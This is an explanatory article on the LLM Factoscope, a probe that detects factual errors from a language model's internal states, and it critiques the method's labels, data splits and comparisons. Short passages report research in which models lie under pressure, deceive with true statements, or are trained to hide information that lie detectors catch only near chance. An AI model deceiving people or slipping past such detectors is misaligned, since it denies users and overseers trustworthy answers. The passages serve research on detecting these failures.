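# LLM Factoscope: detecting factual errors from a language model's internal states

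## What the Factoscope is and which internal signals it reads

The LLM Factoscope detects factual errors in the output of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, without looking anything up. When a language model is about to produce a word, the Factoscope records four kinds of numbers from the model's internal computation, and a small neural network uses them to label the word factual or non-factual. Jinwen He, Yujia Gong and four co-authors at the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed it.

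He, Gong and colleagues (2023) posted *LLM Factoscope* as a preprint on 27 December 2023 and last revised it on 18 July 2024. The final version appeared in August 2024 in the Findings of ACL, a companion volume to the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' yearly conference. The preprint's abstract reports an accuracy above 96 percent without mentioning the data behind the figure. In the published abstract, He, Gong and colleagues (2024) specify that the figure is for a dataset they collected, and they add that human lie detectors inspired the method.

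LLM Factoscope addresses hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false statements. These errors matter most in uses such as medical consultation and legal advice. One way to catch them is to compare the answer with an external database, which works only if the database contains the fact and is kept current. Another is to ask the model the same question many times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. This multiplies the computation required and misses any error the model repeats every time. LLM Factoscope is designed to judge an answer without a database or repeated sampling, but building the detector still requires known facts because it learns from labelled examples.

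### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) use the example "Mike Trout plays for the" in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. The model splits this phrase into five tokens and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using that vector and those of earlier tokens, so the last token's vector can end up carrying information from the whole phrase. The model converts this final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A likely next token here is "Angels", the name of Trout's baseball team.

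Each layer also contains neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it and passes the sum through a simple function; the result is its activation. GPT2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model included in the Factoscope study, has 48 layers with 6,400 such neurons in each.

Researchers who have a model's weights can inspect all of these numbers and train a much smaller program, called a probe, on them. Usually, they feed the language model statements already labelled true or false, take the vector at the last token from one of the later layers, and train the probe to predict the label from that vector alone. The Factoscope is also a kind of probe, but it draws on every layer. Levinstein and Herrmann found that a probe may learn a feature that merely correlates with truth in its training set, and the Factoscope shares this risk.

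The LLM Factoscope paper calls methods that read a model's internal states "white-box" and methods that use its outputs and their probabilities "black-box." Other writers often reserve "black-box" for methods that use only the text. Anyone can run a white-box method on a model with downloadable weights, but if a model is available only through a commercial interface, only the company that runs it can.

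Three of the Factoscope's four signals depend on a technique called the logit lens. Normally a model applies its output step once, after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer. If *h* is the vector at the last token after layer *l*, and *W* is the matrix that the model uses to turn vectors into scores for tokens, then the probabilities at layer *l* are

*p*(*l*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*)),

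where "norm" is a rescaling that the model applies before its output step and "softmax" turns the scores, or logits, into positive numbers that sum to 1. The trick works because each layer adds a correction to a running vector and does not replace it, which tends to keep the layers in a common format. It works less well near the bottom of the stack, where the resulting words are often nonsense.

### The four signals

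For the prompt "The film titled The Shining was directed by", the correct continuation is "Stanley", for Stanley Kubrick. The Factoscope takes all its readings at the last token, "by", when the model has processed the whole prompt but has not yet output anything.

The activation map is the most direct of the readings because it records the activation of every neuron in every layer at that token, with no interpretation step. For GPT2-XL, this is a 48-by-6,400 grid, or about 307,000 numbers.

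The final-output rank is the rank, at each layer, of the token that the model eventually outputs. Suppose that token is "Stanley". At each layer, the logit lens gives a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT2-XL's vocabulary, and the rank of "Stanley" is one plus the number of tokens with a higher probability. With made-up figures, "Stanley" might rank 9,000th after layer 5, 30th after layer 18 and 1st from layer 25 on. The signal is the list of these ranks, one per layer. The detector has no access to the right answer, so if the model outputs "Steven" instead, the list tracks "Steven". When the model always outputs its most probable token, the last rank is 1 for both true and false answers, so any useful information must be in the earlier ranks.

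The top-k token indices are the vocabulary numbers of the most probable tokens at each layer, and the Factoscope records ten per layer (k = 10 in the paper). For the Shining prompt, one might expect articles and other common words in the early layers and first names in later ones. The indices distinguish a layer whose ten candidates are all directors' names from one that mixes names with "the" and "a", even if "Stanley" has the same rank in both.

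The top-k probabilities show how likely each of those ten candidates is. "Stanley" may lead at some layer with a probability of 0.9, or with 0.12 and the other candidates close behind, and the rank and indices can be identical in both cases.

These signals overlap a good deal. Once the final token enters the top ten at some layer, the indices show its rank, and all three logit-lens signals derive from the same vector. The Factoscope's classifier takes in all four signals. It is a Siamese network, which places examples of the same class close together.

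### The examples behind the choice

"LLM Factoscope" motivates its four signals with observations on particular models and prompts. For activations, it counts how often each neuron in GPT2-XL is highly active when the model answers correctly, then selects the 64 neurons with the highest counts in each layer, 1 percent of the 6,400. These neurons are assumed to be related to factual answers, but the count alone cannot show that, because a neuron that is highly active on nearly every prompt will also be selected. Comparing the neurons' activity on correct and wrong answers helps if none of those answers were used to pick the neurons. Otherwise, the selection produces some of the difference.

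In the example for the final-output rank, the rank settles after layer 22 for a correct answer but is still fluctuating after layer 35 for a wrong one. Early settling shows only that the later layers did not change the leading candidate, which could happen wherever a prompt has one dominant continuation, true or false. A model that had absorbed the common mistake that Sydney is the capital of Australia might settle on "Sydney" just as early. The model may still have retrieved a stored fact midway in the correct case and had none to retrieve in the wrong one, so that its candidates kept changing until the end. For the top-k signals, LLM Factoscope shows the four leading tokens in each of the last five layers, which illustrates the data but covers only a small part of them.

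The first version of the paper also plots activations from Llama-2-7B, a model Meta released in 2023, on six queries about film directors. The model got three right and three wrong. Six queries are weak evidence, because a neuron unrelated to correctness can still separate the right answers from the wrong ones. There are 20 ways to choose which three queries are the correct ones, and in two of these the correct queries have the three highest or the three lowest activations. An unrelated neuron therefore has a one-in-ten chance of separating right from wrong perfectly. In a model with 300,000 neurons, about 30,000 would do so by chance, and a reader who looks over a whole activation map is bound to see some of them.

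The two groups may also differ in ways other than correctness. A model is more likely to correctly name the director of a famous film than of an obscure one, so a pattern that accompanies correct answers may actually accompany famous films. Examples like these are a reasonable way to decide what to measure, but estimating an error rate and separating correctness from fame or confidence require many prompts of different kinds.

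*LLM Factoscope* treats a correct next word as a sign that the model has retrieved knowledge. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, point out that a model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored the author's birthplace, or because the name sounds Swedish. Both completions are labelled "factual". If recall and lucky inference look different inside the model, the factual class mixes the two, and we can learn little about the rest of the class from a clear example of recall.

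### The lie-detector analogy

A polygraph measures a person's breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning, on the theory that lying causes changes the person cannot suppress. "LLM Factoscope" compares a model's internal states to these bodily signs. The comparison fits the procedure, since both methods ignore the content of the answer and examine what happens inside the respondent. The problem is that a polygraph is supposed to detect lies, whereas the Factoscope is supposed to detect factual errors.

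Philosophers disagree about the exact definition of lying. On the traditional account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a liar states something he or she believes to be false and intends the hearer to believe it. The statement itself can be true or false. Someone who says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and believes it, is not lying even if there are none. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional account, the prisoner lied even though what he said was true.

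*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to language models using three quantities: the model's statement S, its belief B and the truth T. A model lies only if S differs from B, and it is inaccurate if B differs from T. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). The Factoscope's labels come from comparing S with a reference answer that stands in for T, without using B.

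Even if B is unobservable in a machine, researchers who study lying have a working substitute. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives to a neutral question, provided it answers related questions consistently. They then apply pressure, for example by asking for a press statement that would benefit from a falsehood, and check whether the answer changes. "The film titled The Shining was directed by" is a neutral prompt, so on this definition a wrong answer either expresses a false belief or shows that the model has no settled belief on the matter, and in both cases it is not a lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, takes a similar approach. Its tests of prompted lying use only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, as evidence that it knows the correct answer. That filter would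 exclude the cases that the Factoscope's training set labels non-factual.

He and colleagues expect some inner conflict when a model errs because they assume that the text used to train language models is mostly factual, so a false output departs from what the model learned. They support this assumption by citing *LLaMA* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's first Llama models. According to that paper, 67 percent of the training text came from CommonCrawl (a large scrape of the web), 15 percent from C4 (a cleaned collection of web pages), 4.5 percent from Wikipedia, and the rest from elsewhere. The paper's description of the data includes a filter that favours web pages resembling those that Wikipedia cites, but no estimate of how much of the text is factual.

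The assumption is plausible for many subjects, but it does not establish the analogy. Training text that is true on the whole may never mention the director of a minor film, or may mention him only once, too rarely for the model to learn the name. The analogy holds only if the model has stored the right answer in the particular case and output something else, and if that mismatch leaves a trace in the internal states that differs from ordinary uncertainty. He and colleagues' labels cannot test either condition, because they do not distinguish errors that contradict stored knowledge from errors due to ignorance.

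Many of the errors probably come from ignorance, which makes the polygraph a poor analogy even for the Factoscope's goal. A sincerely mistaken witness should pass a polygraph test, but the Factoscope has to flag the mistake. A speaker can also deceive with true statements, which a working Factoscope should label factual. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some language models reliably deceive this way.

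The analogy also compares the Factoscope to a technology that does not yet exist for language models. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something and verified from their written reasoning that they knew what they were hiding. Two earlier detectors, one of them a probe on activations, scored 0.52 and 0.50 in balanced accuracy on these models, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe reached 0.65. The study did not include the Factoscope, and its detectors had a different task. An error detector can be useful without succeeding at that task, because it can flag many wrong answers if a model's internal states show that it is guessing, even if the model did not know the right ones.

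## How the data are built and the classifier is trained

To train the detector, He and colleagues needed many answers from each language model, labelled right or wrong. Their dataset contains 247,246 prompts, each paired with its correct answer. The facts come from tables on Kaggle (a dataset-sharing website), Wikidata (a free database run by the foundation behind Wikipedia), and a dataset that Meng and colleagues made for research on editing facts inside language models. They fall into eight categories, averaging about 31,000 pairs each. The categories contain individual relations, or kinds of fact, such as book-author and athlete-country.

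Each relation has several templates, which are sentences with a gap for a name. A film-director fact might appear as "The film titled The Shining was directed by" and as "The director of The Shining is". Varied phrasing makes it harder for the detector to rely on one sentence pattern. It also means the dataset may contain far fewer separate facts than prompts.

He et al. have the language model complete each prompt and compare the first word of the completion with the reference answer. If that word spans several tokens, they join the tokens before comparing. They label the case factual if the two match and non-factual otherwise, then balance the two classes within each relation.

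Balancing factual and non-factual answers within each relation prevents the detector from scoring well just by recognising the relation, without learning anything about errors. Suppose a model names the right country for 80 percent of athletes but the right author for only 10 percent of books. On an equal mix of the two, a detector could reach 85 percent accuracy by calling every athlete answer factual and every book answer non-factual. On balanced data, the same method scores 50 percent. The detector may still be able to exploit differences between templates, because the data are not necessarily balanced within each template. If one template produces correct first words more often than another, the detector can gain accuracy by recognising the template.

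Balanced data also make a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be in use. If a detector is right on 95 percent of each class, 95 percent of its alarms on balanced data are correct. But if the language model is wrong only one time in ten, the same detector flags 95 errors and 45 correct answers out of 1,000, so about a third of its alarms are false.

### What the label measures

The label depends only on the first word of the model's continuation. If the model continues the Shining prompt with "Stanley", the case is labeled factual, even if the next word would have been "Kramer". If the model continues with "the", as the start of "the American filmmaker Stanley Kubrick", the case is labeled non-factual, although the finished sentence would be true. An evasive opening is also labeled non-factual, as in the *LLM Factoscope* example whose prompt contains the word "Beekeeper".

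This label is stricter than the usual definitions of hallucination. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) separates two criteria that researchers often confuse. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answer does not support. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific false claim. If the reference is just "Stanley Kubrick", the answer "Stanley Kubrick, who also directed Barry Lyndon" is a hallucination under the first criterion but not the second. The word "the" makes no claim, so it is not a hallucination under either criterion, but the Factoscope's rule counts it as an error.

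Valjakka and colleagues also compared automatic labels with human ones, using 900 answers from three language models. Two people independently judged the factual correctness of 300 of these answers and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The automatic methods, which included word-overlap scores and seven language models acting as judges, agreed with the human labels substantially less, and many erred mainly in one direction. Those answers were free-form, whereas the Factoscope's prompts call for a name immediately, so a first-word check may cause fewer labeling errors there. Checking a few hundred labels by hand would show how often it is wrong.

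A more lenient rule accepts any answer that contains the reference. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses this rule because exact matching would reject "Italian is the official language of Italy" when the reference is "Italian". A first-word rule would accept that sentence but reject "The official language of Italy is Italian". In a hand check of 750 responses, the paper's rule was right in more than 95 percent of the English cases and more than 88 percent of the others.

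Refusals remain hard to label under either rule, and current work treats them in opposite ways. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) also searches the whole response for the reference, and labels a refusal as a hallucination if the reference is absent. The Factoscope's labels likewise count such refusals as errors. *CHORD* (2026) has a language model sort answers into correct, hallucinated and abstaining, then merges the abstentions with the correct answers. A detector trained on CHORD's labels therefore learns to accept "I don't know", whereas one trained on either of the other two sets learns to flag it.

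The Factoscope may therefore learn partly to tell a named answer from filler. This is an inference from the labelling rule, but the signals make that distinction easy to learn. When the model outputs its most probable token, that token heads the last layer's list of top-k indices, so the classifier's input in effect shows whether the model is about to output "the" or "Stanley". Suppose 40 percent of the non-factual cases begin with filler. A rule that flags filler and passes everything else would be right on all the factual cases and 40 percent of the non-factual ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 70 percent, even though it could not tell Kubrick from Spielberg. Scoring the detector only on answers that begin with a name would remove this advantage.

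### The split between training and test data

After balancing, the datasets differ greatly in size between language models. Llama2-7B has 57,614 training cases and 24,593 test cases, together 33 percent of the full set of prompts. StableLM, a 2023 model from Stability AI, has 3,445 training cases and 1,377 test cases, together 2 percent of the full set.

The size of the StableLM data may be a clue about the labels. If He and colleagues ran every prompt on StableLM and balanced the classes within each relation by discarding the surplus, the smaller classes held only about 2,400 cases in total. If the smaller class was always the correct one, StableLM's first word was right about 1 percent of the time, which would suggest that the model often began with something other than a name. But they may have run only some of the prompts, in which case we can infer little about StableLM's answers from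 the total.

*LLM Factoscope* reports an 80:20 split between training and test data, but its printed counts give 70:30 for Llama2-7B and 71:29 for StableLM. An 80:20 split of the Llama2-7B cases would have left about 16,400 for testing. The discrepancy does not favour the detector, since it leaves less data for training, but anyone repeating the experiment has to choose between the stated ratio and the one the counts give.

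A more serious uncertainty is whether different phrasings of one fact can appear in both the training and test data. He and colleagues do not mention a rule against this. If a fact has three phrasings and each has a 70 percent chance of going into the training data, a test prompt has a 91 percent chance (1 − 0.3²) that at least one of the other two is in the training data. A language model that has not learned who wrote a book will probably get the author wrong under every phrasing, so the detector could do well on the test prompt by recognising the book.

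Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, measured a similar effect. They used ScientistQA, a dataset from earlier work by Hu and colleagues that contains several questions about each person. They trained neural-network probes and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer. One split kept all the questions about a person on the same side, and the other divided the questions at random. The table shows the results for questions about facts that the language model had learned.

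| Language model | Probe, people kept apart | Probe, random split |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.765 | 0.904 |
| Mistral | 0.681 | 0.867 |
| Qwen | 0.713 | 0.863 |

On the full set of questions, which includes facts that the models did not know, the score of Mistral's probe rose from 0.585, not far above guessing, to 0.788. The two arrangements also differed in how many times the data were divided and averaged, so shared people may not explain the whole gap. However, Tong and colleagues tested another detector, which removes keywords from the question and measures how the model's preference changes. Its score for Mistral rose only from 0.824 to 0.846, which suggests that the probes benefited particularly from familiar people.

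The Factoscope also reads internal states, and two phrasings of one fact are more alike than two different questions about one person. If its data were split randomly, its accuracy on familiar relations may be inflated by a similar amount or more. Assigning each film, book or athlete to either the training or the test set before generating the prompts would prevent this.

### Preparing the signals

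The four signals have very different scales. A probability lies between 0 and 1, while a rank in GPT2-XL can range from 1 to 50,257. Unscaled ranks would make a network respond mainly to the early layers, where the token the model eventually outputs is still thousands of places down and a change of 500 places may mean nothing. The preprocessing is supposed to turn a rank *R* into a number near 1 when the token is at the top and near 0 when it is far down.

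The formula printed in *LLM Factoscope* does something else:

1 / [(1 − *R*) + 1 + 10⁻⁷].

At rank 1, the bracket is 1 plus a tiny constant, so the result is about 1, as intended. At rank 2, the first two terms cancel, leaving only the constant, so the result is ten million. From rank 3 on, the result is negative. The simpler formula 1/(*R* + 10⁻⁷) behaves as the text describes.

| Rank *R* | Printed formula | 1/(*R* + 10⁻⁷) |
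|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 10,000,000 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | −0.125 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

Programmers often add a small constant to a denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The simpler formula doesn't need one when ranks start at 1. The printed formula could divide by zero without the constant, but adding it only replaces an undefined value with a very large one.

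The mistake may be only a typographical error. The printed formula would also give sensible values if *R* were a score already rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, since the results would then run from 0.5 to 1. The detector's accuracy is not enough to determine which formula the experiments used, because the part of the network that takes the ranks as input compresses them into a limited range. A value of ten million would mask other information at that layer but would not necessarily make training fail.

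### The network and its loss

The classifier has a separate branch for each signal. The activation map, the top-k indices and the top-k probabilities each go through a ResNet18, an 18-layer network originally designed for images. The network slides small filters over a grid of numbers to detect local patterns. The final-output ranks go through a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a running summary. This suits the ranks because they are ordered from the bottom layer to the top.

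An image network is a less natural choice for the activation map. Such networks are efficient on images partly because they assume that neighbouring pixels belong together, and these usually do belong to the same object. That assumption has no basis in the activation map, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons along with their connections would change the ResNet's input but not the language model's output. The ResNet can still learn from the map because each neuron is always in the same column.

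Each branch produces 24 numbers. For GPT2-XL, the activation branch starts from about 307,000 numbers and the GRU from 48 ranks. The network joins the four results into a vector of 96 numbers and reduces it to 64. It then applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and rescales the vector to length 1. The result is a point in a 64-dimensional space, where training should bring factual cases close to one another and move them away from non-factual ones.

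Training works on three cases at a time: an anchor *a*, a positive *p* from the same class, and a negative *n* from the other class. The same network, with the same weights, turns all three into points, which is why it is called Siamese. If *d* is the distance between two points, the triplet loss is

max(*d*(*a*, *p*) − *d*(*a*, *n*) + 1, 0).

The loss is zero when the negative is at least 1 (the margin) farther from the anchor than the positive is. Otherwise, training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss.

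Here is a made-up example with two dimensions instead of 64. Suppose the anchor is the Shining prompt, which the model correctly continues with "Stanley", and the network places it at (0.8, 0.6). Another factual case is at (0.96, 0.28) and a non-factual one is at (0.28, 0.96). The straight-line distances from the anchor are about 0.36 to the positive and 0.63 to the negative, so the loss is 0.36 − 0.63 + 1 = 0.73. The anchor is already nearer to its own class, but by less than the required margin of 1. After more training, the anchor might be at (0.96, 0.28), the positive at (1, 0) and the negative at (0, 1). The distances are then about 0.28 and 1.20, and the loss falls to 0.08.

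A margin of 1 is large for this space. No coordinate is negative and every point has length 1, so two points can be at most √2, or about 1.41, apart. The loss can reach zero only if the anchor and the positive are within about 0.41 of each other, so training pushes each class into a fairly tight group. That may be hard for the non-factual class, which contains wrong names as well as filler.

The first version of *LLM Factoscope* printed the loss with similarities in place of distances but kept the order of the terms. Similarity is high when points are close, so minimising that expression would push members of the same class apart. If the anchor's similarity is 0.9 to the positive and 0.1 to the negative, as training should achieve, the loss is 1.8, but swapping the two values lowers it to 0.2. The later version uses distances and has the correct sign.

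He and colleagues trained the classifier for 30 passes over the data in batches of 64, using Adam, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights. The results come from a single run, so they do not show how much the accuracy depends on the random starting weights. The accuracy also depends on which cases are in the test set. With 1,377 independent cases, an accuracy near 90 percent has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for the 24,593 cases of Llama2-7B. Rephrasings of the same fact are not independent, so they would widen both margins.

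### Labelling a new answer

The trained network maps each case to a point in space but does not assign it a class. To classify a new case, the Factoscope compares its point with those of a support set of 100 labelled examples and gives it the label of its nearest neighbour.

Suppose the language model continues "The film titled Jaws was directed by" with "Stanley", when the right answer is Steven Spielberg. The system records the four signals at "by", and the trained network maps them to the point (0.6, 0.8), again in two dimensions. If the nearest factual example is at (1, 0) and the nearest non-factual one is at (0, 1), the distances are 0.89 and 0.63, so the Factoscope labels the answer non-factual. Because only the nearest example counts, one support example with a wrong label can make the Factoscope mislabel every new case closest to it.

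An ordinary classifier would end with an output for each class and need no support set. He and colleagues prefer the support set because it can be extended to a new kind of fact by adding labelled examples, without retraining the network. This works only if the network already places true and false answers of the new kind in different regions. If it mixes them together, their nearest neighbours will often have the wrong label, whichever examples are in the support set. Other designs can also be adapted quickly. For example, fitting a small linear classifier to the 64 numbers for each of 100 new examples would take seconds and leave the rest of the network unchanged.

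## Accuracy against probes and uncertainty methods

*LLM Factoscope* compares the Factoscope with five other detectors on six language models, including two sizes of Vicuna, a chat model made by training Llama 2 further on conversations. The Factoscope labels 96.1 to 98.3 percent of answers correctly, depending on the language model, when tested on kinds of fact that appear in its training data. Guessing would score 50 percent, since half the answers are factual.

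| Detector | What it uses | Accuracy over the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Factoscope | Internal states from every layer | 96.1–98.3% |
| Activation classifier | Neuron activations from one layer | 78.5–88.8% |
| SAPLMA | The vector from one layer | 80.1–86.3% |
| Output probability | The probability of the model's own answer | 65.7–86.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT | Several answers to the same prompt | 55.1–64.6% |
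| Self-labelling | The model's verdict on its answer, true or false | 10.5–40.5% |

### How the rival detectors work

The activation classifier is a fully connected neural network that He and colleagues trained on the neuron activations of a single layer, which for Llama2-7B gives 11,008 numbers per answer. SAPLMA comes from Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. It passes the layer's output vector (4,096 numbers for the same model) through three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 neurons to produce a probability that a statement is true. Both methods need the model's weights and labelled examples, but they add very little computation.

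Neither is a linear probe, so the comparison leaves out the simplest detector of this kind. Both have intermediate neurons that let them respond to combinations of numbers that a linear probe's weighted sum would miss.

Azaria and Mitchell originally designed SAPLMA to judge complete statements, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". It reads the model's internal states after the model has processed the statement, while the Factoscope reads them before the answer appears. SAPLMA was less accurate on text that a model had written itself. On 245 sentences by OPT-6.7b, a 2022 model from Meta, its accuracy was 56 to 64 percent, depending on which layer it read. Using some of those sentences to choose a better cut-off raised accuracy on the rest to between 65 and 71 percent.

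The other three methods don't use internal states. Output probability accepts an answer if the model gave it a high enough probability, which the model computes anyway. SelfCheckGPT checks whether repeated samples agree, which needs only text but takes a lot of computation. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* that it is also a poor fit for questions with several valid answers. Self-labelling asks the model whether its own answer is true, which takes one more prompt.

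The Factoscope falls between these in the computation it needs. Applying the output step at all 48 layers of GPT2-XL takes about 3.9 billion multiplications, compared with roughly 1.5 billion for the model to process one token, and the image networks add more. Generating several extra answers usually still takes more computation. Training the detector took less than 24 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

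### Is the comparison fair?

The Factoscope and the two single-layer classifiers learn from labelled answers, while the other three methods have little or no such training. The gap between the two groups therefore reflects both access to internal states and training on the same kinds of fact. Output probability could benefit from such training too. Suppose a model is usually right when it gives a country a probability of 0.4, but usually wrong when it gives an author's first name the same probability. A separate cut-off for each relation would then catch more errors than a single one. The Factoscope may be able to learn this adjustment by combining the last layer's top probabilities with the activation map, which He and colleagues believe depends heavily on the kind of fact. Even without this adjustment, output probability reached 86.8 percent on its best model, slightly above SAPLMA's best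 score.

The single-layer classifiers are closer rivals to LLM Factoscope, but the activation classifier was also at a disadvantage because He et al. fixed one layer for each language model and reported no search for a better one.

| Language model | Layer used | Activation classifier | Factoscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 31 of 48 | 88.0% | 96.1% |
| Llama2-7B | 23 of 32 | 88.8% | 96.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 23 of 32 | 83.1% | 98.2% |
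| StableLM-7B | 12 of 16 | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| Llama2-13B | 32 of 40 | 88.2% | 98.3% |
| Vicuna-13B | 32 of 40 | 78.5% | 97.4% |

The choice of layer can affect accuracy considerably. When Azaria and Mitchell ran SAPLMA on Llama2-7B, its average accuracy was 83.0 percent at layer 16, 76.2 percent at layer 24 and 71.1 percent at the last layer. Their test used complete statements on unfamiliar topics, so the drop at later layers may be different here, but layer 23 is probably not the best choice for this model. The Vicuna results also raise doubts about the choice of layer. Each Vicuna model uses the same layer as the Llama 2 model of the same size, yet the classifier scores 5.7 points lower on the smaller Vicuna and 9.7 points lower on the larger one. The Factoscope shows no such consistent drop. Vicuna's further training may have moved the useful information to other layers, although the answers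 and the size of the dataset also differ between models.

StableLM's score is also odd because it ties for the highest in the table, even though the detector had by far the fewest training cases for this model. More data normally helps, so StableLM's errors may be easier to recognise. That would happen if many of them began with filler such as "the".

The strangest result is self-labelling's score of 10.5 percent, since a model that always answered "true" would score 50 percent. *LLM Factoscope* does not explain it. The experiment may have reversed the labels, but correcting that would raise the score to 89.5 percent, higher than either single-layer classifier. This is hard to believe of such small models. When Azaria and Mitchell asked OPT-6.7b to judge statements, it scored no more than 52 percent without examples in the prompt, and about 54 percent on average with them.

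More likely, the models often failed to give a usable label, and the experiment counted each failure as an error. A model that gave usable labels for only 21 percent of the prompts, and guessed on those, would score 10.5 percent, while one that guessed on 81 percent would score 40.5 percent. GPT2-XL and the plain Llama 2 models had no training in following instructions, so they could easily have continued the text instead of giving a verdict. In either case, the figures are weak evidence about whether a model can judge its own answers. More capable models can judge simple claims. For example, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly labelled 84.4 percent of OPT's 245 sentences.

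### Where the gain comes from

He and colleagues tested each signal's contribution on GPT2-XL by adding the signals one at a time. The activation map alone reached 94.5 percent accuracy. Adding the final-output rank raised this to 95.5 percent, the top-k indices to 96.0, and the top-k probabilities to 96.7. The single-layer classifier scored 88.0 percent on the same model, so about three quarters of the improvement over it came before any logit-lens signal was added. Much of that earlier gain probably comes from reading every layer, but the network and training method also differed from the single-layer classifier's.

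The contributions of the other three signals are about as large as the unexplained variation between experiments. For GPT2-XL, with what appear to be the same settings, accuracy is 96.1 percent in the main comparison, 96.7 in the test of added signals, and 95.4 in a test of different values of k. For Llama2-7B, it is 96.7 percent in the main comparison and 93.2 in a test of support-set sizes. If the test cases were independent, chance in choosing them would account for a few tenths of a point. He and colleagues report a single run and say that repeated runs gave similar results, but they provide no figures, so the half-point increase from the top-k indices could be noise.

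The experiment on k, the number of tokens per layer, also suggests that training is somewhat erratic. Accuracy was 92.3 percent with two tokens, 90.4 with four, 94.8 with six, 93.5 with eight and 95.4 with ten. With k = 4, the complete detector did worse than the activation map alone, although its input included the same map. Either the extra signals sometimes reduce accuracy, or scores vary by several points between training runs.

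The size of the support set had a smaller effect. On Llama2-7B, accuracy was 93.8 percent with 50 examples and 91.4 percent with 250. At the usual size of 100, the detector classified 8.0 percent of the wrong answers as factual and 5.8 percent of the correct ones as wrong.

He and colleagues also replaced parts of the detector with simpler networks. The detector's accuracy fell from 95.4 percent to 94.5 with a fully connected network for the activation map, to 94.3 with one for the probabilities, and to 91.5 with a simpler recurrent network for the ranks. But it fell to 73.6 percent with a fully connected network for the token indices.

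*LLM Factoscope* takes this as evidence that the ResNet18 is essential for the token indices. The result doesn't show that the indices carry much information, since adding them had raised accuracy by only half a point, and a detector that ignored them should have stayed near 95 percent. More likely, the simplified branch trained badly and lowered the detector's accuracy because its 24 numbers still fed into the final 64-number point. Leaving the branch out would have been better than simplifying it.

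An attribution analysis gives a rough idea of which layers the detector relies on. Integrated gradients starts from a neutral input, gradually changes it into the real one, and adds up how much each input value affects the detector's output along the way. For all four signals, the most influential features were mainly in the middle and later layers. In the example that He and colleagues plot, most of the positive contributions come after layer 15. They averaged the activation map's contributions within each layer, so positive and negative contributions from different neurons could cancel out. The analysis describes only the detector, so a layer that helps it spot errors doesn't necessarily cause them.

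If the early layers matter so little, a detector that skipped them might do just as well. The ablations do not include this test, so they do not show whether the Factoscope needs every layer or only a few.

### Simple and complex probes

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested whether elaborate detectors outperform simple probes, but none of those discussed here reruns the Factoscope. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, make the strongest case for simple probes. They used three language models with seven or eight billion parameters and three datasets. Their simple detector was logistic regression, a linear probe that turns a weighted sum into a probability. They added regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps a probe with about 4,000 weights from fitting noise in its training examples.

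This linear probe averaged an AUROC of 0.952 at the best layer for each model and dataset. Lee and colleagues designed twelve alternatives and could score eleven of them on familiar data, where they reached only 0.680 to 0.890. Two of these translate internal vectors into scores for vocabulary words, as the logit lens does, and they scored 0.680 and 0.885. SAPLMA reached 0.919. A carefully trained neural network scored within 0.002 of the linear probe in every case, and averaging probes from five layers raised the mean only to 0.954.

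Lee and colleagues propose a geometric explanation based on the line from the average internal vector for true answers to the average for false ones. An answer's position along this line alone gives an AUROC of 0.834. Removing that direction from the vectors lowers the AUROC to 0.499, which is chance level. A linear probe can use this kind of difference directly, so more flexible networks have little room to improve on it.

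Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reached a similar result with three models and four datasets. In all twelve combinations, a linear probe's AUROC was within 0.01 of a small neural network's. Their accuracy differed more. On a set of simple facts about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets, both probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998, but the neural network's accuracy was 2.9 to 6.2 points higher. The linear probe ranked true answers above false ones almost perfectly, but the standard cut-off of 0.5 was in the wrong place. These facts resemble the Factoscope's, but the near-perfect scores may be inflated, because the 400 training and test items come from only 78 facts and many of those facts probably appear in both sets.

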